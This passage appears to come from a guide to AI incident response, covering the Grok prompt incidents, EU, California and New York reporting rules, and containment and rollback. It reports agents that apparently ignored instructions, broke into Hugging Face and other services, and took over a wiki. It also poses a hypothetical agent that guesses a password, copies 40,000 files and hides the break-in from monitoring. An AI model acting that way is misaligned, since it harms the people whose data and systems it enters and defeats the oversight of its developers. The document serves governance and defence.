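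The first warning came in February 2025, when users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had added it without approval. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company reverted the change once people pointed it out and that "the system is working as it should". Public scrutiny had served as a detective control, but nothing had stopped the change from going live.

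On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one question about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had changed its name, so almost any test question would have exposed the fault.

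xAI did have a review process for prompt changes by then, but the person who made this one got around it. In its statement, which IT-Online reproduces, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The second promise addresses the fault most directly, provided that the server itself rejects any prompt without a recorded approval. xAI did not disclose who made the change or what happened to them, so outsiders cannot judge how many people had the power to do it.

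The July failure happened differently. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before a post reaches Grok's model. According to the company, the update accidentally added old instructions to the model's input. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

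xAI says that it tests each new model before connecting it to Grok, and then tests the two together, including the system prompt. In July the model was the same, and nobody had set out to edit the prompt. A gate that opens a review only when someone replaces the model or edits the prompt file would have had no reason to stop this update. Publishing the prompts, as xAI had promised in May, would not have revealed the problem either if the published file left out lines that other code added later.

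A canary would probably have helped. With 1% of the traffic on the new code, about 99% of the bad replies would never have appeared. xAI's account does not mention a canary. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 but did not disable the bot until about 3:15 p.m. Detection was fairly quick and the response was slow, but $d$ includes both delays because it covers all the time between a harmful reply and the moment the release stops.

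The simplest protection is to gate the text that the model receives. Before each release of a prompt, tool or ordinary code, the software can send a sample post through the whole chain, capture the complete instructions just before they reach the model and compare their hash with the approved hash. Any difference blocks the release until someone has read and tested the new text. Repeating the comparison every few minutes on the live server would also catch an employee changing the prompt there directly, as may have happened in May.

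## What counts as an incident and who must be told

Some faulty changes get past the release gate, and others come from a supplier and never reach it, so someone has to notice failures, judge how serious they are and tell the people who need to know. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm, or fails in a way that requires a response. Reporting laws use narrower terms such as "serious incident", so an organisation that recorded only reportable incidents would leave most of its failures unrecorded.

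### Five events at the mortgage bank

| Event | Closest term | Does the bank open an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A tester finds that an unreleased calculator crashes on incomes above £1 million | Bug: a fault in the system, whether or not it has affected anyone | No, the team fixes it before release |
| The index software deletes documents after a year, and the policy on irregular income is eleven months old | Hazard: a condition that could lead to harm | No, if someone changes the setting in time |
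| The chatbot tells a freelancer they can afford a £400,000 flat, and a loan officer corrects this before they spend anything | Near miss: harm could have followed but did not | Yes, because other customers may have had the same answer |
| A customer objects that the chatbot would not predict next year's interest rates | Complaint: someone's statement that something is wrong | No, the bank told it not to make predictions |
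| An intruder uses a stolen staff password to copy 3,000 conversations | Security breach: access, alteration or disruption without permission | Yes, although every answer was correct |

A bug can cause an incident, and a complaint can be the first evidence of one. The self-employed customer complained in June about an incident on March 6, when the chatbot left out the warning about irregular income.

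Official definitions also differ. According to *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the European Commission's draft advice on reporting, the OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it results in actual harm, and calls a potentially harmful event an AI hazard. Under that definition, the freelancer's wrong estimate would be a hazard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a *serious* incident, so one wrong estimate probably would not qualify. The bank should therefore record what happened and who was affected as well as the label, so that it can reclassify the event under another definition.

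### Why AI incidents are hard to recognise

Unlike a website crash, harm from a chatbot can be spread so thinly that nobody sees more than a small part of it. Suppose 2,000 customers a month apply for a mortgage after using a bank's chatbot, and the bank normally refuses 10% of them. A new prompt then makes the chatbot overstate what some people can afford, and refusals rise to 12%. A loan officer who handles 40 applications will see about five refusals instead of four and has no reason to be suspicious. An analyst who adds up all the applications will find 240 refusals instead of 200, an increase that chance alone would produce in fewer than one month in 300.

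The errors are also plausible. A wrong estimate of £1,450 a month looks just like a correct one, and customers ask the chatbot because they can't easily work out the figure themselves.

Some failures have no clear beginning. Suppose the share of relevant answers that include the irregular-income warning falls by half a percentage point a month, from 99% in January to 96% in July. An alarm set to go off at a two-point drop from one month to the next will never go off. If the bank compares each month with January instead, the alarm goes off in May, but nobody can say which day the incident began. The code of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu) therefore lets a report give approximate start and end dates.

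### Signals, severity and who may declare

User reports helped reveal the Claude Code caching bug, but they depend on users recognising a bad answer. Automated checks, such as the bank's nightly test questions, run whether or not anyone complains, but they find only the failures someone thought to test for.

The bank can also watch for changes in the chatbot's behaviour without judging each answer. If the chatbot normally calls the affordability calculator in 30% of conversations and that falls to 12% one morning, it may be making up estimates. A sudden fall in refusals deserves as much attention as a rise, because customers complain when a chatbot refuses to answer but rarely complain when it answers something it should have refused.

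Outsiders sometimes notice incidents that the organisation misses. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The site was DSEwiki, a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, and Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages there. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the code of practice already listed public forums among the places a developer could monitor. Developers who sign the code must also review media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and business customers how to report problems. The bank should get its supplier's contact address for these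 reports before an incident occurs.

A signal shows only that something may be wrong, so someone has to decide how urgent it is. The bank could use level 1 for serious or spreading harm, level 2 for bad advice that has reached several customers, and level 3 for a failure that has affected nobody. At level 1 the duty engineer wakes the head of mortgage lending and calls the lawyers, while a level 3 failure can wait until morning. Early evidence is usually poor, so it is safer to treat an incident as too serious at first and downgrade it later.

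Any member of staff should be able to declare an incident, because a false alarm takes an hour or two to deal with, while a missed incident can continue for months. Only someone with no stake in the release should be able to close an incident or lower its level. For example, the head of mortgage lending approved prompt 18, so someone else should decide whether its missing warning was minor.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

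The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Commission's draft guidance describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to the level stated in the provider's technical documentation. It gives a significant drop in accuracy as an example, so gradual drift can count as a malfunction.

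A system can cause harm "indirectly" even when a human decision comes between the two. The test in the draft is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the malfunction. Its examples include a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan, and a bank that denies a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. The bank therefore can't argue that its chatbot caused no harm just because loan officers make the decisions. The draft does exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors.

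The four kinds of harm are:

- **(a) Death or serious harm to health.** The draft includes hospital stays and psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day.
- **(b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Losing financial records can qualify, but only if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them. A good backup can therefore make the difference between a reportable incident and one that is not.
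- **(c) Infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights.** The Act does not require this infringement to be serious. The draft nevertheless limits reports to significant interference "on a large scale", such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.
- **(d) Serious harm to property or the environment.** For property, the draft looks for damage that prevents its intended use, with a loss above 5% of the purchase price.

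The limit in (c) spares authorities many minor reports, but a court could decide that the Act's wording does not support it. The limit is also hard to apply when harm is spread over many small cases, because a company has to add them up before it can tell whether it has anything to report.

The complaint about irregular income meets the first half of the definition because the chatbot malfunctioned and the customer would probably not have paid for a survey without its answer. But a wasted survey fee is not damage to property as the draft uses the term, and one customer does not count as a large scale, so the bank would probably have nothing to report under Article 3(49).

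### Article 73 and its deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the latest permitted dates:

| Event | Latest report after becoming aware |
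|---|---|
| Infrastructure disruption under (b), or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The draft guidance applies the two-day deadline only if the breach is also a serious incident.

The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider has not been told, so a deployer that waits a week may use up half of the provider's time. Under the draft, deployers should therefore notify providers within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including the report. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the inquiry.

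Banks have a narrower duty under Article 73. Providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft applies this to financial companies covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires them to report major technology incidents. DORA would determine whether the bank had to report a week-long outage of its mortgage chatbot. The AI Act would also apply if the chatbot steered applicants from minority neighbourhoods away from loans.

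Who receives the report can also depend on who developed the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), after the Digital Omnibus the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, and it receives some of the incident reports. The bank built its chatbot on another company's model, so it would report to a national authority.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the article took effect. For credit assessment and other Annex III uses, however, it has no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply on December 2, 2027, a date that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms.

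The final guidance is also late. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft on September 26, 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*), but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The 24-hour rule for deployers and the "large scale" test could still change.

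### Reporting duties for the largest models

The bank's supplier already has to report serious incidents, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the deadlines in days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own.

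The comparison below uses the code, the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the final version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | To developers that signed; the legal duty behind it dates from August 2025 | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
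| Trigger | The harms in Article 3(49), or a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition as California's |
| Clock starts | When the developer learns that its model was involved | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that justify a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | 15 days | 72 hours |
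| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Follow-up | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional |

In both states, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

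A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning a weapons, cyberattack or loss-of-control event, for example, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
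- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These thresholds are very high. If someone stole a copy of a supplier's most powerful model and nobody was hurt, neither state would require the supplier to report the theft alone, but the EU code would require a report within five days.

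### One break-in under four sets of rules

Suppose the bank has turned its chatbot into an agent that can use outside services and counts as high-risk. On Monday, January 10, 2028, the bank discovers that the agent guessed a password, entered a credit agency's database and copied 40,000 people's files to check customers' incomes. The bank tells its supplier the same day.

Under Article 73, the bank has to consider only fundamental rights. Copying the files probably breached data protection law, and the scale seems large, at 40,000 people, so the bank should report no later than January 25. If the files cover people in several EU countries, this may be a widespread infringement, and the report would be due by January 12. DORA and data protection law may require separate reports.

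The supplier's model carried out a cyberattack. If the attack is serious enough, the supplier has until January 15 to report it under the code. The supplier does not have to report it to California or New York at this point, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion.

On January 13, the supplier's engineers find that the model hid the break-in from the company's own monitoring. The deception may meet the last part of the American definition if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The supplier would then have until January 16 to tell New York and until January 28 to tell California. But the supplier itself judges whether the risk was materially higher, and if it decides that it was not, neither state will hear about the deception.

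### Fast reports and accurate ones

A company that reports within three days may name the wrong cause, take engineers away from stopping the harm, or send the authorities many false alarms. A later deadline is likely to produce better reports, but other users of the same model may suffer the same failure in the meantime.

Cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring less information at first. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning about a severe incident within 24 hours and a notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the code of practice, the first report similarly covers the harm,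 the known chain of events and the response, while the root-cause analysis can come later. Article 73 also allows the first report to be incomplete.

California's 15-day deadline seems unnecessarily long. Its reporting form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information within 72 hours, and its clock starts only when the developer has good grounds to believe that an incident occurred. That standard also makes it harder to delay a report by postponing the internal conclusion. In both states, a developer that later finds its first report was wrong "may" correct it but does not have to, which harms accuracy more than a short deadline does.

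### Public and confidential reports

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California officials can share the reports with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted (CalMatters, 2025). Each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised totals, and New York's first is due in 2028.

Confidentiality encourages companies to report early and frankly, before they know whether they were at fault. It also keeps details of an unrepaired weakness from attackers. The code of practice also reduces the legal worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

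But a confidential report gives no warning to a bank that uses the same model, and an anonymised total a year later will not show which model failed. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of the Californian reports are unclear. It would be better to keep the first report confidential, then publish a short notice naming the model and the fault once the developer has fixed it. The developer would lose some privacy, but its customers could check their own systems.

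### How many incidents go unreported

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how uncertain the duty to report is. In one of them, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

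OpenAI also filed a report on the DSEwiki takeover. Hennis doubts that the takeover was a serious incident in the legal sense, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, likewise found that the code's deadlines did not cover this kind of event. Hennis cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover for weeks before disclosing it publicly. Neither the company nor the Commission has said when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the authorities learned of the takeover promptly.

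OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the decision not to file may have been lawful. Still, it is odd that a company would report agents filling a wiki with messages but not a security incident.

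By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request suggests that the Commission did not have complete reports, though it may only have been checking what it had already received.

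Under-reporting is likely for other reasons too. The developer usually has the evidence and decides whether an event crosses the threshold. New York's maximum penalty for a first failure to report is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer it applies to. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a much stronger incentive if the Commission can show that a report was due. Members of the public can also file reports in California, and will be able to in New York, but they rarely see what happens inside a developer's tests.

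No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it received in 2026. California's first count is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A count of zero could mean a very safe year or a year of break-ins in which nobody was injured, so it is best read alongside the incidents that journalists, researchers and victims disclosed over the same period.

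## Containment and rollback

Once the bank has declared an incident, it has to stop the harm, usually before anyone knows the cause. Containment is any action that stops harm from continuing or spreading. Rollback returns the model or its configuration to an earlier version. Repair removes the fault, recovery brings back normal service, and shutdown turns the system off. Each of these can happen without the others:

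| Action | How it can happen alone |
|---|---|
| Containment | The bank turns off the chatbot's affordability estimates but leaves the faulty prompt in place |
| Rollback | The bank restores prompt 17, but a nightly email job keeps sending customers estimates made under prompt 18 |
| Repair | Engineers add the missing warning to the prompt while the chatbot keeps running |
| Recovery | The supplier's faulty server drops out of use and good answers return, though nobody has found the fault |
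| Shutdown | The bank switches off an agent, but the loan applications it has already queued still go to the underwriters |

In the rollback and shutdown examples, the harm continues because the system's bad answers have already reached other software. Before the bank calls an incident contained, someone should trace where those answers went.

### From a filter to a withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early account of what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Most research on severe AI risks at the time dealt with tests before release, but O'Brien and colleagues assumed that some dangerous models would pass those tests. They listed ways to restrict who uses a model, how often, with which capabilities and for which purposes, and ways to shut it down.

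The list is meant for developers of the most advanced models, but a bank can use most of it too. The table starts with the mildest measure and applies the list to a version of the mortgage chatbot that can also submit loan applications. The last column gives one sensible way to divide authority, though no law requires it.

| Measure | Example | Cost | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter an output | Block any estimate without the warning about irregular income | Some good answers disappear and some bad ones get through | Software or the duty engineer |
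| Disable a tool | Turn off the affordability calculator | Customers lose a feature and loan officers get more calls | Duty engineer |
| Limit rates | Allow each customer five questions an hour | Frequent users have to wait, and the harm only slows | Duty engineer |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the key that lets the agent submit applications | Anything else that uses the key stops too | Duty engineer or security team |
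| Restrict users | Keep the chatbot open only to staff | Customers lose the service | Head of mortgage lending |
| Pause the service | Close the chatbot and show a phone number | Staff have to answer every question | Duty engineer in an emergency |
| Withdraw the model | The supplier removes it for all customers | Every product built on it may break | The supplier or a public authority |

The order is only a rough guide. If the agent shares its key with the software in the bank's branches, revoking the key does more damage than closing the chatbot, so each agent should have its own key.

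Companies can also combine measures. In one scenario from the paper, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some people use them for a political destabilisation campaign. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

Responders usually have to decide whether to pause a system before they are sure that anything is wrong. Suppose pausing the chatbot costs the bank £2,000 an hour in staff time, and the suspected fault, if real, costs customers £10,000 an hour. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 20% (2,000 divided by 10,000). A bank that waits until it is fairly certain will therefore wait too long, especially if money cannot repair the harm.

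### Who can act at 1 a.m.

O'Brien and colleagues let each company decide how to divide the authority, but they offer some examples. Any worker on a Toyota production line can trigger a pause by pulling the "Andon cord", and Amazon's support agents can remove a product from sale after reports of defects. They also recommend automatic restrictions where people would react too slowly.

Another of its scenarios begins at 1 a.m., when a model starts giving replies unrelated to users' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

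The automatic trigger in that scenario is less impressive. It closes access for most users when users have marked 3% of replies as unsatisfactory. About 15% of replies are wrong in the first hour, rising to 30% over the next, but people see only a tenth of the wrong replies because other software consumes the rest. If the threshold means 3% of all replies, and users mark every wrong one they see, they mark only 1.5% in the first hour, and the trigger fires when 30% of replies are already wrong. To act when 3% are wrong, the company would need a threshold of 0.3%.

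An EU authority that receives a report of a serious incident has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall or withdrawal. Latham & Watkins warns that reports often lead to regulatory action.

### Work since 2023

Many organisations still lack plans for containment and rollback. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and does not include playbooks in its examples of recommendations that could benefit those companies.

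*SoK*, a 2026 review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, recommends planning for containment before release. Under its "bounded deployment", a system has narrow permissions, is isolated from other systems, needs human approval for some actions and can be rolled back. The review also proposes judging systems by how quickly a failure is contained after it is detected. The bank could measure this in a drill by planting a harmless fault and timing the response from the first alarm to containment.

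Companies now also sell containment tools for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one, Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach its goals. Its maker says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that check the credentials, but the tool cannot block a login that nobody knows the agent has.

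### What a rollback needs

Containment often leaves customers without part of the service, and rollback can be the quickest way to give it back. OpenAI used it in April 2025 to remove its faulty GPT-4o update. The bank needs five things for a rollback:

1. a stored earlier version that it has tested or, for a hosted model, continued access to the same snapshot
2. the prompt, settings, tools and index that it tested with that version
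3. enough computing capacity to serve every customer with it
4. a way of switching over that staff have rehearsed
5. a check that the earlier version does not have the same fault

Rollback requires enough capacity to run the old version, which is easy to overlook because that version has plenty of machines until the new one takes them over. A company that runs its own 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, has to load 140 gigabytes for every copy. At one gigabyte a second, that takes less than two and a half minutes, but only if machines are free. Keeping the old version running on a few machines for the first weeks after a release helps. A bank that uses a hosted model should check that its request limit for the old snapshot is still high enough.

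Rehearsals can reveal problems that a written plan misses. For example, restoring prompt 17 does not remove prompt 18's bad answers from conversations already under way. The software sends the chat history to the model with each new message, so the chatbot may repeat the mistake. The bank has to close those conversations or remove the faulty replies from the history.

To check the old version, staff can ask it the question from the complaint, but one good answer doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. By the $3/n$ rule for release tests, staff need about thirty good answers in a row to rule out one that affects 10% of replies.

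### Why restoring the weights can fail

None of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 touched the model's weights, so restoring older weights would have fixed nothing.

Even when new weights caused the fault, the old ones may not work with newer parts of the system. Suppose the bank returns to model 6 after changing its calculator to require annual instead of monthly income. Model 6 was fine-tuned on the old format, so it enters a customer's monthly income of £3,000 as annual income. The calculator then shows that almost every customer cannot afford a mortgage.

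A rollback can break search in a similar way. Many search systems use a separate model to turn each document and each question into a list of numbers, then look for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. If the bank restores the old search model but keeps the index that the new one built, the question's numbers are no longer comparable with the documents' numbers, and the chatbot receives irrelevant passages.

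Restoring everything causes a different problem, because an index from March contains March's interest rates. The bank has to add the current rates and rules to it, which creates a combination the bank has never tested. It should run at least a short test before customers use the result.

### Payments already sent and files already deleted

Suppose the bank's agent charges each of 200 customers a £300 survey fee twice and sends the money to surveyors. Rollback prevents further mistakes but does not return the £60,000 the customers were overcharged. The bank also needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the effects of earlier ones. It can refund the customers from its own funds and ask the surveyors to return the duplicate payments.

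A compensating action may not restore everything to how it was, as undoing an edit in a document does, because it comes later and often depends on other people. Some surveyors may refuse to pay, and a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime has lost more than £300. Compensation can also go wrong. If the refund software stops halfway and someone restarts it from the beginning, 100 customers get £600 each. To prevent this, the bank can label each refund with the number of the payment it offsets and reject a second refund with the same label.

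The bank can restore deleted files only from a backup, and it loses any changes made since that backup. It cannot recall a sent email, so it can only send a correction.

Making actions reversible in advance is usually cheaper than correcting them afterwards. The software could hold each payment for an hour, and could move deleted files to a folder that it empties after thirty days. The bank could then cancel many of the wrong payments instead of trying to recover the money. An hour's delay matters little for survey fees, but it may be too long for someone who is due to complete a house purchase that afternoon.

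Some organisations promise to fix the system but do nothing about the customer's loss. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer they could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, records that the airline said it would update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

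### Public weights and retired models

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. It can release a corrected version and warn people, but anyone can keep using the old copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. However, public weights make rollback easier for a deployer. A bank, for example, can keep its own copy of an older version for as long as it likes, because no supplier can retire it.

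A known good state that relies on a hosted model can be restored only until the supplier retires that model. Once the supplier retires model 7, the bank still has prompt 17 but no longer has the model it tested the prompt with. The bank should record the retirement date beside each known good state and test a replacement before that date. A second supplier is also useful because access can end without notice, as it did when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The simplest fallbacks, such as a web form connected to the calculator, need no language model.

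### Dependent users and worse versions

Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that many others have built on, since a shutdown could break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths.

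They therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance. Contracts that promise minimum uptime should also make an exception for emergencies, so that suppliers don't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. Letting essential users keep the faulty model is a poor substitute for a fallback. In the 1 a.m. scenario, exempt customers kept access and continued to get wrong replies to about 15% of their requests.

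Sometimes the earlier version has a worse flaw. Suppose prompt 18 dropped the warning about irregular income but also closed a gap that let one customer see another's details. Returning to prompt 17 would restore the warning but expose customers' details again. The bank would do better to keep prompt 18, turn off the estimates and fix the prompt. To make that choice quickly, staff need a list of known flaws for every stored version, including flaws found after the version left service. If nobody knows whether the earlier versions share the fault, a developer may have to withdraw those too.

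### Stopping harm without losing the evidence

Both containment and rollback can destroy evidence. Restarting a server erases its working memory, restoring an old index may overwrite the faulty one, and wiping an agent's notes removes the entry that misled it.

Under Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must not "perform any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities of that action, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website.

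Read literally, the ban covers only investigations, and the provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission. The European Commission's draft guidance is broader and covers any change that could harm the assessment. Its list of factors includes overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools, modifying logs, and making software updates or configuration changes to the components involved, so restoring an old prompt could count.

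Neither the article nor the draft makes an explicit exception for emergencies, but a provider can presumably still act at once to stop harm, since the same paragraph requires corrective action. The provider can send the authorities a short notice immediately and add the details later. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary of the draft, reports that the Commission expects providers to answer authorities' questions within 24 hours.

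Engineers can satisfy both aims by taking a snapshot first. The bank would copy the prompt, settings, index, agent notes, logs and recent conversations, and record the model's version. A script can start the copy as soon as a severe alarm goes off. The bank cannot copy the supplier's serving software, so it should send the supplier the ID numbers of the affected requests the same day and ask it to keep its own records.

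A bank with a faulty loan chatbot can often contain the harm without changing the chatbot. It can send customers to loan officers and keep the chatbot running on an isolated server, without customer access or working credentials, so that investigators can question the version that failed.

Whether to wait for the snapshot depends on how fast the harm is occurring. If the copy takes ten minutes and the fault harms 100 people a day, waiting adds less than one case on average. If a bank's agent is making a wrong payment every second, waiting adds 600 wrong payments. In that case, the bank should revoke the agent's payment key immediately and take the snapshot afterwards. Revoking the key doesn't change the agent's prompt or notes, so little evidence is lost.

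### What organisations do in public

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents, one of them run by the OECD. Each entry was represented by a single news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions that the article said people took in response. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting problem removed nine more. The model assigned each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 response types.

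| Response | Share of classified entries, lowest to highest repository |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or rollback of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The sorting was fairly consistent. In a sample of 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. But all three had only the names of the types, not definitions, and some types overlap. For example, a separate type, "Incident Response & Recovery", also covers containment and restoration. CNET's parent company paused AI-written articles after errors, which is plainly containment, but neither of the two entries on the case was classified as a restriction.

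The figures do not mean that organisations contained only a fifth to a quarter of incidents, because journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about an engineer quietly restoring an old prompt. Some of the responses they report are only promises, and the same incident can appear in more than one repository. Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any response reduced harm.

After Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token and investigated the possible impact. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service that spring after correcting several violations, before the authority had finished its investigation.

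### The dispute over an emergency stop

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

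The main case for such a law is the break-in at Hugging Face. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI lacked a kill switch, because the models were its own and it could presumably have stopped them within minutes of noticing. A requirement to detect such behaviour quickly might have prevented more of the harm.

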